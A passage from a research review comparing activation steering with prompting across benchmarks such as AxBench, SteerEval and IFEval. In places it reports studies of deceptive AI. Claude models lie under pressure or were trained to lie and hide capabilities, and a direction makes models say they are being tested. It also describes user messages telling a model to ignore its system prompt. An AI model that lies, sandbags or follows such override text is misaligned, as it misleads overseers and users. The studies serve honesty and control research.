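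The results for the two smaller models are evidence against the idea that steering gives a model a lasting prior. In the persona formula, the term am stays the same however many examples follow. The good fit on personas is consistent with either a change in the prior or a fixed amount of extra evidence, because both would add the same constant. Still, estimating a coin's bias is a different task from choosing between two personas, and the formula may be right about personas even if the interpretation is wrong.

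Li and colleagues also found that models can weigh the same evidence very differently depending on its form. Across nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, a written-out record of 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 new observations, while a summary giving only the totals had the weight of 9 to 151. An ideal observer would give both a weight of 64, and larger models came no closer to this than smaller ones. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, both forms had a weight of 58 to 67. γ probably depends on format too, so a value fitted to question-and-answer examples may not apply to the same information in a summary.

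### Adding a vector to a prompt with examples

If the two effects add, using both should give more control than using either alone. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports this for the style and content of summaries, where combining a prompt with moderate steering often had a larger effect than even strong steering alone. The formula could explain this because a prompt can supply log-odds that the vector could supply only at strengths where it starts to break down. However, many other formulas would also predict that two methods work better than one.

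Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues reported in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (June 2026) that steering helps less when the prompt already contains examples. They had four models write training data for sentiment and topic classification in 11 languages, including Amharic, Slovak and Javanese. They then trained a smaller classifier on each set and tested it on human data, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

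The "quality" vector is the difference in means between human-written text and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. A second kind of vector represents the target language. The table shows how many F1 points steering with the quality vector at an early layer added, compared with the same kind of prompt without steering.

| Model | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
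|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.70 | 1.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.55 | 2.99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.53 | 2.91 |

Steering helped less when the prompt included examples in 21 of the 24 combinations of model, vector and layer. The three exceptions were all quality vectors in the two larger models. Cegin and colleagues call this smaller improvement saturation, and suggest that the examples already make the model's output more like human writing, which leaves less for the vector to improve.

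The formula predicts saturation in probabilities but not in log-odds, where a given steering strength always adds am. In the worked example, one unit of steering adds 3 percentage points with no examples, 23 with 16 examples and only 1 with 64. For a behavior that starts out rare, the formula therefore predicts that the first examples will make steering more effective, and that steering will help less once the examples have taken the model well past the crossover. Bigelow and colleagues saw this saturation directly in Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers were close to 100% persona-matching at every strength in the working range when the prompt was long.

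This explanation fits the results for the larger models less well. Llama 3.1 70B needed fewer examples than the 8B model to adopt a persona, so examples should have brought it closer to its ceiling and left less for steering to add. But in Cegin and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model showed more saturation.

Their measure may be responsible, because they used a classifier's F1 score rather than the probability of a behavior. That score can rise because steering makes the training data more varied, and it has its own ceiling. They also chose the best strength separately for each case, so am wasn't constant. A direct test would fix the strength, vary the number of examples, and check whether steering changes the log-odds by the same amount each time.

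## Which method scores higher on general benchmarks

When AxBench came out in January 2025, prompting outscored every steering method on average, usually by a wide margin. On the two Gemma 2 models that AxBench uses, the best trained steering vectors now score slightly higher than its prompts, but vectors computed as a plain difference in means still score far lower. Steering does better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, though the study that found this gave steering more chances than prompting.

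### What AxBench measures

Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. The website Neuronpedia gives a short machine-written description of each autoencoder feature. They sampled a separate list of 500 descriptions for each of four layers (10 and 20 in Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B). The concepts that Xenos and colleagues later reused include "words related to fishing activities and experiences" and "references to islands and geographical locations".

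For each concept, the model answers ten requests from AlpacaEval, a standard set of chatbot instructions, while a prompt or a vector steers it toward the concept. If the request is to write a poem and the concept is baseball, a good reply is a poem with baseball in it. Replies stop after 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini then scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, and AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. GPT-4o mini gets the reply but not the request when it scores the concept, so a reply can't lose concept points for mentioning baseball when the request is unrelated to it.

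GPT-4o mini also writes one prompt per concept, which goes before the request. An example from Jørgensen and Hansen includes the instruction that the model "must always incorporate the concept of baseball" into its responses. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated this procedure with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got a score of 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as AxBench's.

The table gives the original scores for the layer-20 concepts. Wu and colleagues included the three fine-tuning methods for reference.

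| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting averages about 1 overall on the 9B model, which is the score of a reply that earns 1 on all three criteria. Using the larger model raised prompting's score far more than the vectors' scores, probably because the larger model follows instructions better.

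On the 2B model, prompting loses the most points on the concept score. Heyman and Vandeputte found that its replies averaged 1.760 for relevance, 1.072 for fluency and only 0.719 for the concept. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, so at least 28% of the replies got a 0 for the concept, and therefore 0 overall. A method that includes the concept more reliably can beat prompting on this model even if its replies are otherwise worse.

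Difference-in-means vectors identify concepts well, but they score low because adding them to activations often fails to produce a good reply about the concept. Wu and colleagues also used each vector as a detector, scoring texts by how far their activations lie along it. On the 2B model at layer 20, a text with the concept outscored one without it about 95% of the time, slightly more often than when a language model was simply asked to rate the text.

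### Better ways to train the vector

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues raised the layer-20 scores of a single added vector to 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the vector scored 0.756 and prompting scored 0.698, so by May 2025 a single trained vector had beaten AxBench's prompts in one of the four settings. At layer 31 of the 9B model, the vector scored 0.624 and prompting scored 1.072. Each layer has its own set of concepts, so the differences between layers may be due partly to the concepts.

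The same paper has the only AxBench comparison here on larger models. With 100 concepts on Gemma 3 12B, prompting scored 1.486 and the RePS vector 1.230. On Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 1.547 and 1.269. These tests allowed replies of up to 768 tokens and used revised concept data, so the higher scores don't show that Gemma 3 is easier to control than Gemma 2. Prompting still had a clear lead on both models, and the improvement from RePS over ordinary training shrank from 0.104 on Gemma 2 9B to 0.011 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.041 on Gemma 3 27B.

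RePS vectors can also suppress a concept. Prompting did this better too when users didn't try to get around the restriction, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 on Gemma 3 12B. But the vector did better when a user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. For 20 rules resembling those in real system prompts, the vector scored 0.870 and a system prompt placed before the message scored 0.427. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's instructions.

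*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network that takes an instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and produces a vector to add to the first model's activations. In the best version, the second network also takes the activations that the user's request produces in the first model, so each request gets its own vector. After training on about 16,000 concepts, this version scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model for concepts seen in training. A version that took only the instruction, and so gave every request the same vector, scored 0.512 and 0.751.

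On concepts it had never seen, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934, below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091 but above ReFT-r1, which trains on examples of each concept it is tested on. HyperSteer's scores are weaker evidence for steering than they appear, because the method still relies on a written instruction. A second network, itself a shortened copy of Gemma, reads the instruction and controls the first model through its activations.

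Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement scored highest among these steering methods. The version that steers every layer and varies the strength by token scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model. The table compares it with simpler versions from the same study, all of which learn to match the activations that a prompt produces.

| What the method adds | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
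|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vector, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| AxBench's prompts | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Most of the improvement came from steering every layer. Varying the strength by token made almost no difference on the 9B model when only one layer was steered, though it added 0.067 when every layer was.

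On the 2B model, the replacement made the concept appear more often than prompting did, but its answers were less relevant to the user's request. Its concept score was 1.064, compared with 0.719 for prompting, and its relevance score was 1.427, compared with 1.760. An operator who cares more about useful answers than about the concept might reasonably prefer prompting, even though the benchmark ranks it lower. Both differences were smaller on the 9B model, where the replacement scored 1.202 for concept and 1.743 for relevance, compared with 1.055 and 1.858 for prompting.

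Small leads on AxBench shouldn't count for much. On Gemma 2 9B's layer-20 concepts, essentially the same prompting baseline scored 1.054 in Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown, 1.075 in the original paper and 1.079 in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a spread of 0.025. HyperSteer's lead of 0.016 is smaller than that spread, so it is best treated as a tie. The replacement's lead of 0.045 over the published figure is larger than the spread, but not by much. Its lead of 0.140 on the 2B model is more convincing.

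### Autoencoder features and fine-tuning

Jørgensen and Hansen used supervised labels to bring autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B close to AxBench's LoRA score. They took the labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". If a feature was active mainly on posts with a certain tag, they labeled it with that tag. They also tested how directly each feature affected the output, but omitting this test made little difference.

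Coming close to LoRA was a big improvement, but LoRA had scored only about 0.6 on this model, well below prompting. Later work suggests that this score underestimated LoRA. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on all 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.641 or less in the original benchmark. A trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 in the same test. On this model, fine-tuning therefore scores at least as high as the best steering method, and both score higher than AxBench's prompts.

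Jørgensen and Hansen's labels helped prompting too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions. Features and prompts had nearly the same concept scores, so the remaining difference in the overall score must come mostly from relevance and fluency, where the replacement model also lost points on Gemma 2 2B.

### Personas at equal coherence

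AxBench mostly tests whether a method can make a model write about a given topic. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas from the *Persona Vectors* pipeline. With each method, the model answered 20 questions ten times each, and judges scored the trait and the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. The table gives each method's estimated trait score at the strength where its coherence equals that of prompting.

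| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Replacement, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Simple vectors did badly here as well, and steering every layer again closed the gap. With every layer steered, varying the strength by token no longer helped consistently. Constant vectors scored higher on Llama 3.2 3B and almost the same on Qwen.

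On the two Llama models, the all-layer replacement beat prompting by about one point or less. It won clearly only on Qwen, where prompting worked less well. This is consistent with the method being trained only on successful prompted replies, which leaves it little room to improve on a prompt that nearly always works.

How well simple vectors score depends on how much coherence an operator will give up. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence fall to 80, the difference-in-means vector's score rose to 74.8 on Qwen, slightly above the score for prompting, which kept higher coherence. The vector scored only 46.1 and 49.8 on the two Llama models, while the all-layer replacement scored above 96 on all three models.

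### Truthfulness, personality and emotion

In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues compared prompting with seven steering methods on four tests. Their own method takes a difference in means and removes the directions it shares with other concepts. It beat the other steering methods in every case. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | Difference in means | Covariance method |
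|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score here is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The personality test covers the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and openness. In the emotion test, the researchers steer the model toward one of seven emotions, such as anger or sadness, while it does neutral writing tasks like a short story about grocery shopping.

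The overall pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with prompting scoring highest on AxBench and the covariance method scoring highest on the other three tests. In Qwen, the covariance method led by only 86.3 to 85.8 on the personality test but by 80.1 to 66.3 on the emotion test. An ordinary difference in means beat prompting on both of these tests in Gemma but on neither in Llama or Qwen. In Llama, it tied with prompting on personality and scored 58.6 against prompting's 74.3 on emotion.

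It is too simple to say that steering is better for traits and prompting is better for topics. A good vector beat a short instruction to focus on the concept, which suits a topic like fishing but is an odd way to ask for truthful answers or a sad story. Xenos and colleagues also gave steering an advantage in how they chose its strength. For personality and emotion, they tried 11 strengths and reported the highest trait score among those that kept both fluency and relevance above 85, using the same prompts for choosing and scoring. For prompting, they used a single instruction rather than choosing the best of several.

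The same instruction did well on AxBench, though, scoring 1.03 on Gemma 2 9B, close to the 1.075 of the much longer prompts in the original benchmark. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different judges and different numbers of concepts, but they suggest that careful wording matters little when the task is to mention a topic.

Xenos and colleagues also tested whether control lasts over a conversation. For each method, they ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3 8B, covering five AxBench concepts. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1 for both concept and fluency, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

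| Method | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance method | 93 | 80 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
| Difference in means | 36 | 10 |

Replies under the system prompt stayed fluent but gradually drifted off topic. Those steered with the covariance vector, which acts on every new token, stayed on topic but became less fluent, and those steered with the plain difference in means became repetitive. The test covered only five concepts, so the nine-point lead at the end is weak evidence that steering lasts longer, but the results do show that a vector that works on one reply can fail badly over twenty.

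### Do the concepts favor prompting?

AxBench's concepts began as written descriptions, so a prompt can repeat the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are also biased toward particular words. Sun and colleagues, who trained HyperSteer on the same labels, also list the labels' quality as a limitation and suggest collecting concepts from people instead.

The list of concepts should help steering in one respect. Each concept comes from a feature at the layer where the researchers add the vector, which gives some reason to think that the model represents it as a direction there. We don't have that assurance in advance for a value like benevolence or a habit like flattery. Poor labels are probably not the main reason for prompting's lead. When Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels, taken from Stack Exchange tags, features improved greatly, but prompting also improved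 and stayed ahead.

The results of Xenos and colleagues support the objection better, because the ranking of methods changed when they tested truthfulness, personality and emotion instead of topics. But the prompts for those tests were weaker, and the persona results are evidence against the objection, since prompts scored far higher than simple vectors on traits. The choice of concepts probably affects the size of prompting's lead on AxBench but can't explain the whole lead.

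Jørgensen and Hansen raise a more basic complaint, that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, whereas they describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model. This advantage matters if the goal is to learn how well researchers understand a model's activations. For someone who only wants to change the model's behavior, the training is a good reason to use a prompt, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is more useful in most applications.

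### Vectors that learn from prompts

Most of the trained vectors learned from prompted responses, so when they outscore prompting, their success is partly due to prompting. On AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote those responses, so the vectors for Gemma 2 2B learned from a stronger model, while the prompted model had only its own ability. This may help explain why steering's largest lead over prompting on AxBench is on the smaller model.

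How a method uses its borrowed examples also matters, however. The difference in means used the same responses as ReFT-r1 but scored about a third as much on the 2B model. Some vectors also do well without prompted examples. For TruthfulQA, Xenos and colleagues used true and untrue statements, and even the ordinary difference in means beat the unsteered Gemma 2 9B. The objection is a good reason not to treat the replacement's scores as evidence that steering works independently of prompting, but it gives little reason to avoid using the vector once someone has trained it.

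### What the judges reward

A judge that looks for a concept is likely to reward replies that mention it openly. AxBench's criteria reserve a score of 2 for concepts that are "more fully and effectively incorporated", and a prompt to include baseball every time encourages such replies. The relevance score does little to correct for this because the judge rates only whether the reply is on topic, not whether it is informative, so a recipe that keeps mentioning baseball could get full marks for both concept and relevance.

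This doesn't necessarily favor prompting over steering. On Gemma 2 2B, the replacement model got a higher concept score than the prompts, but its answers were less relevant. The judge may therefore give higher scores to whichever method pushes the concept hardest. It also scores some replies too low. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that matched the target topic but got a 0 for the concept, and they suggest giving the judge a few worked examples.

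Fluency scores are also unreliable. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies from four steering methods and the unsteered model, using the same scale as their judge, Qwen 2.5 32B. The people gave 77% of the replies a 2 for fluency, while the judge gave most of them a 1, and the correlation between the two was only 0.19. A reply that scores 2 for concept and relevance but 1 for fluency gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5 overall, so the judge's strictness may explain part of the gap between prompting's 1.075 and the maximum of 2.

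The human ratings put the five conditions in the same order as the judge. On individual replies, they also correlated moderately with the judge's scores for concept and relevance (0.55 for each). But most replies had only one human rater, and when several people rated the same reply, they agreed on the concept score only 55% of the time. The study didn't include prompting, so it supports the ranking of the steering methods but can't confirm that people would prefer the prompted replies on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen's smaller trial with Danish students found no clear bias toward any method, though the students were more generous than GPT-4o mini on some scores.

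## Which kinds of behavior suit each method

Steering vectors come closest to matching prompts on broad qualities that apply to a whole reply, such as an enthusiastic tone or an outgoing personality. They do much worse when the reply has to contain a particular word, imitate a particular person or have a set number of sections. Most of the evidence comes from models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and some of steering's apparent successes look weaker once reply quality is taken into account.

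### From a broad aim to a single word

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, present SteerEval, a benchmark that tests the same aim at three levels of detail. One of its personality aims looks like this:

1. Express autonomy.
2. Express autonomy through self-directed choice, by making decisions instead of deferring to others.
3. Use the word "self-authored" to express autonomy.

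Many different replies would satisfy the first level, while a text search can check the third. SteerEval applies the same scheme to sentiment, where the third level might require "hooray", and to language features, where it might require "(i.e.,". Each level in each domain has eight concepts. Each concept has 70 pairs of answers for building a vector, 5 for choosing its strength and 30 for testing. The answers in a pair have similar wording, but only one fits the concept. Xu and colleagues built a fourth domain separately, for patterns of reasoning such as deduction.

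In SteerEval, GPT-4.1 mini scores each reply from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, as in AxBench. On 432 replies, GPT-4.1 mini's concept scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, and 0.96 at the third level, where scoring requires little interpretation. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's averages over all four domains.

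| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.16 | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Difference in means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 |

Prompting scores near 3 at every level, while the difference in means falls almost to the score for no steering. Apparently no strength produced the required word reliably, so the search for the best strength usually selected the weakest setting, including for seven of the eight words for personality. Garbled text didn't cause the drop, since the replies at the third level stayed fluent and on topic. The RePS vectors got the word into more replies, but those replies were less fluent and followed the user's instruction less well than the prompted ones.

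At the broadest level, vectors can match or beat a plain prompt. Excluding reasoning, the better of two vectors beat the plain prompt in seven of nine combinations of model and domain across Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its largest lead was on personality in Llama (2.97 against 2.46). This comparison favors steering, because the better vector was picked after seeing the results and steering used 70 pairs of answers while the prompt had none. When the prompt included three of those pairs, the vectors beat it in only two of the nine combinations and tied it in one.

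The three examples raised prompting's overall average from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen and from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama, but only from 3.10 to 3.12 on Gemma. Xu and colleagues tried up to 16 examples, and the first few usually gave most of the benefit. For exact wording, more examples sometimes made the results worse.

The breadth of the aim explains only some of the results. On personality, RePS scored above the plain prompt at the second level too, in all three models. On reasoning patterns, every vector scored below the plain prompt even at the first level. The best vectors there scored 2.69 on Gemma, 2.19 on Qwen and 2.19 on Llama, while the prompt scored 3.08, 3.26 and 3.43. "Reason deductively" is a broad request, but following it means stating premises at one point in the reply and drawing a conclusion at another, and a constant vector makes the same change at both points.

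### Including a word and avoiding one

A simple vector can sometimes make a model use a particular word. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) took 20 ordinary requests, with and without an instruction to include the word, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt. Adding this average difference to the activations of Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B made them include the word more often. SteerEval's vectors come from written answers instead, and in Hundia and colleagues' tests, results depended heavily on where activations were recorded. Simple vectors may therefore be capable of better results at this task than their near-zero scores on SteerEval.

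The same method backfired when the model was supposed to avoid a word. A vector built from instructions not to use the word made it more likely to appear, perhaps because those instructions mention it. Stolfo and colleagues instead built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. In one example, a model prompted not to use the word "step" still wrote "these steps", but it avoided the word when the researchers also subtracted the vector.

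### Fifty behaviors on one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the methods on a wider range of behaviors, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their 50 behaviors fall into five groups:

- public figures, such as Marie Curie
- persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates
- the Big Five personality traits
- misaligned behaviors, such as deception and sycophancy
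- style cues, such as writing in capital letters

The prompt was simply "You are", a description of the persona and the question. The vector was a difference in means, built from five prompts for the behavior and five against it, each combined with 20 questions. Bas and Novak added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. These are the average trait scores:

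| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style cues varied a lot. Steering worked for double spacing, for instance, but often did worse than prompting on capital letters. Results also varied widely within the other groups. The vector for hallucination scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on the trait, while the vectors for Marie Curie and a doctor scored 40 to 60 points lower.

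Steered replies were less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, which the trait scores don't measure. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines (Llama and GPT-4.1). Coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. According to Bas and Novak, the steered model often lost track of the question and focused entirely on the behavior.

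This makes the near-ties on personality and misaligned behaviors much less impressive. If someone asks about train times and gets a page of worrying in reply, the answer could score close to 100 for neuroticism and still be useless. The harmonic mean of the personality score and the average coherence and relevance scores is about 56 for steering and 85 for prompting. These figures are rough because the coherence and relevance averages cover all five groups, and personality replies may have been better or worse than average.

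Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests support the same conclusion. On the same model, steering with a difference-in-means vector scored less than a third as high as prompting when the two methods produced equally coherent replies. The tie on misaligned behaviors in Bas and Novak's study probably depends on accepting much less coherent replies. The hallucination score may also be inflated, since replies that no longer address the question are likely to contain made-up claims.

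The ranking of the groups is uncertain too. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, and personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Public figures were the only group that did badly in both the table and this experiment.

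Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between examples for and against a behavior predicted how well a vector would control it, and found essentially no relationship across the 50 behaviors (a correlation of −0.045). Hundia and colleagues used that distance only to choose a layer for one behavior, so the two findings are compatible. Collecting more examples did help. With the vegan persona, vectors built from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the replies became incoherent.

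### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak explain their results by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. In their view, a steering vector can make a model's responses more anxious or more flattering, but can't supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie.

The prompt "You are Marie Curie" contains only her name. The facts about her come from the model's weights, which are the same under steering. If knowledge explains why prompting works better here, the difference must be in how well each method gets the model to use what it already knows. One plausible reason is that the name adds tokens where the model can gather information about Curie to use in its reply, while a steering vector adds none.

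The experiment doesn't test this directly. The trait score combines Curie's manner with the facts of her life, so a low score could mean wrong facts, the wrong voice or a reply that made little sense. Counting correct biographical details in equally coherent replies would be a better test. Bas and Novak also steered only at layer 15, and they acknowledge that another layer might suit some of the failed behaviors better. Vectors can make a model bring up a specific subject, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet, but impersonating a scientist is harder than mentioning a bridge.

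SteerEval provides evidence that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Using the word "self-authored" requires no facts about the world, yet simple vectors failed at it completely. Vectors may work when the same change helps throughout the reply, which would explain both studies better. Every sentence can sound anxious, but an impression of Curie needs to mention radium in one sentence and her childhood in the next. Writing in capital letters doesn't fit this explanation, because it requires the same change to every word, and steering still often did worse than prompting.

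### Format instructions

Format is easier to score than personality because a program can check it. IFEval is a set of requests with instructions that can be checked this way, such as answering in JSON or without commas. Heyman and Vandeputte used a version that Stolfo and colleagues had adapted for steering, with 12 types of format instruction and 14 languages to answer in. The 26 formats and languages count equally, so languages make up more than half of the score. When steering is used alone, the prompt leaves out the instruction.

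The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, with a coherence score out of 100 in parentheses. The replacement is Heyman and Vandeputte's method with a separate strength for each token, trained here to make the prompted replies more probable.

| Model | Neither | Stolfo and colleagues' vectors | Replacement, one layer | Replacement, every layer | Prompt | Prompt and one-layer replacement |
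|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 (92.4) | 29.0 (86.5) | 62.8 (89.1) | 69.0 (85.4) | 72.5 (84.6) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 (94.3) | 39.1 (88.8) | 54.9 (89.5) | 68.7 (90.6) | 66.8 (88.6) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 (90.5) | 19.8 (89.8) | 62.7 (87.6) | 61.1 (84.1) | 61.8 (81.5) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 (96.6) | 30.8 (96.1) | 66.1 (95.5) | 71.9 (82.3) | 85.7 (94.8) | 93.1 (94.6) |

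Models followed the instruction much less often when steered with simple vectors than when prompted. The better of the two replacements came within four points of prompting on the three smaller models but remained well behind it on Gemma 2 9B, which follows written instructions best.

Using both methods worked better than using either alone. Adding the one-layer replacement to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 points (Gemma 2 9B) to 24 points (Mistral 7B). It also lowered coherence by 6.0 points on Mistral, 4.1 on Gemma 2 2B, 2.4 on Phi-3 Mini and 0.2 on Gemma 2 9B. An operator who can use both methods has good reason to combine them for strict formatting, at least on Gemma 2 9B.

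Part of the loss in coherence probably comes from obeying the instruction, with either method. Mistral's coherence dropped from 90.5 to 81.5 with the prompt alone. Stolfo and colleagues found that steering lowered the quality of replies about as much as writing the instruction in the prompt did, except in a few cases where the steered model repeated itself or wrote nonsense. They also suggest that combining the two methods helps because models tend to drift away from a written instruction as a reply gets longer, while a vector acts on every new token.

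### Why one vector can't ask for three sections

Five of the 12 format types involve a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections or the wording of the closing sentence. Stolfo and colleagues build one vector per type by averaging over all its versions, which removes that detail.

Suppose the first number in an activation represents dividing the reply into sections, the second represents "two" and the third represents "three". An instruction to write two sections might shift the activation by (4, 1, 0), and an instruction to write three might shift it by (4, 0, 1). The average shift is (4, 0.5, 0.5). Adding this vector would encourage sections but favor neither number, and the steered model's prompt doesn't contain the instruction, so nothing else specifies how many sections to write. Varying the strength by token doesn't help, because the number is still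 missing.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore repeated the comparison without those five types. The replacement that steers every layer scored higher than prompting on Phi-3 Mini (78.8 against 67.6), Gemma 2 2B (77.6 against 67.8) and Mistral 7B (68.7 against 63.4). It still scored lower on Gemma 2 9B (78.1 against 85.4), where its coherence was also 11 points lower. Two thirds of the remaining types are languages, so these results are mainly evidence that steering can change which language a model writes in.

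A researcher could build a separate vector for every number, just as Stolfo and colleagues built one for every word. They considered this impractical for length limits, which can be any number of words, sentences or lines. Instead, they built one vector for brevity and varied its strength. Phi-3 Mini's outline of a film plot shrank as follows:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
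| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

Adjusting the brevity vector's strength gives an operator gradual control over length that would be hard to get from wording alone, but it doesn't set an exact length. A strength of 20 produced three sentences for one request and might produce five for another. Stolfo and colleagues got better results by stating the limit in the prompt and using the vector only to make the reply shorter. For every limit from one to five sentences, Phi-3 Mini complied more often with the vector than without it.

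### Honesty in larger models

Anthropic has compared prompts and vectors on its own commercial models. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to make models lie less in five situations. It defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. In two of the situations, an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 lies under pressure. For example, it plays a campaign worker whose job is to win votes, or gives wrong answers to users who seem to intend harm. The other three use versions of Sonnet 3.7 or the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 that were trained to lie or to hide what they could do. None of the methods could use labeled examples from the test situations.

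For steering, Wang and colleagues used a conversation in which the system prompt gave harmful instructions and the user asked whether the assistant had harmful goals. They subtracted the activation at the end of a denial from the activation at the end of a confession, and added the difference to the model's activations at a middle layer. Their prompts for comparison ranged from one sentence telling the model to be completely honest to 128 worked examples.

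Steering made the models more honest, but less so than simple prompting or fine-tuning. The models were honest 27% of the time without any intervention. The best fine-tuning raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Prompts could also improve the results of the other interventions, including steering, so combining methods helped here as it did with formatting.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to identify lies in transcripts, and measured how often a lie got a higher score than a truthful statement. Guessing would give 0.5. Plain prompting reached 0.82, while steered models averaged 0.54. The vector apparently interfered with an ability the models already had.

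This test of steering was limited because the vector came from a single pair of examples, which tends to produce a noisy direction, and the researchers tried only a narrow range of strengths. They caution that the weaker methods might improve with more work, that honesty may be an unusually hard concept to steer, and that steering has already been useful in safety audits of advanced models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the campaign-worker situation, found that representation engineering can make models more honest under pressure.

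The result is also compatible with Xenos and colleagues' finding that a vector worked better than a short instruction on TruthfulQA, since a model can repeat a common misconception without lying, and they derived their vector from many statements rather than a single pair.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that separates evaluations from ordinary use. Steering Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models toward the evaluation side made them more likely to say that they were being tested. The largest increase in the judge's average score was about 0.7 for Olmo 3 7B Think but only 0.2 for the 32B version. These increases are relative to unsteered models, so they don't show whether telling a model in the prompt that it is being tested would have a larger effect.

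## Steering a model toward particular human values

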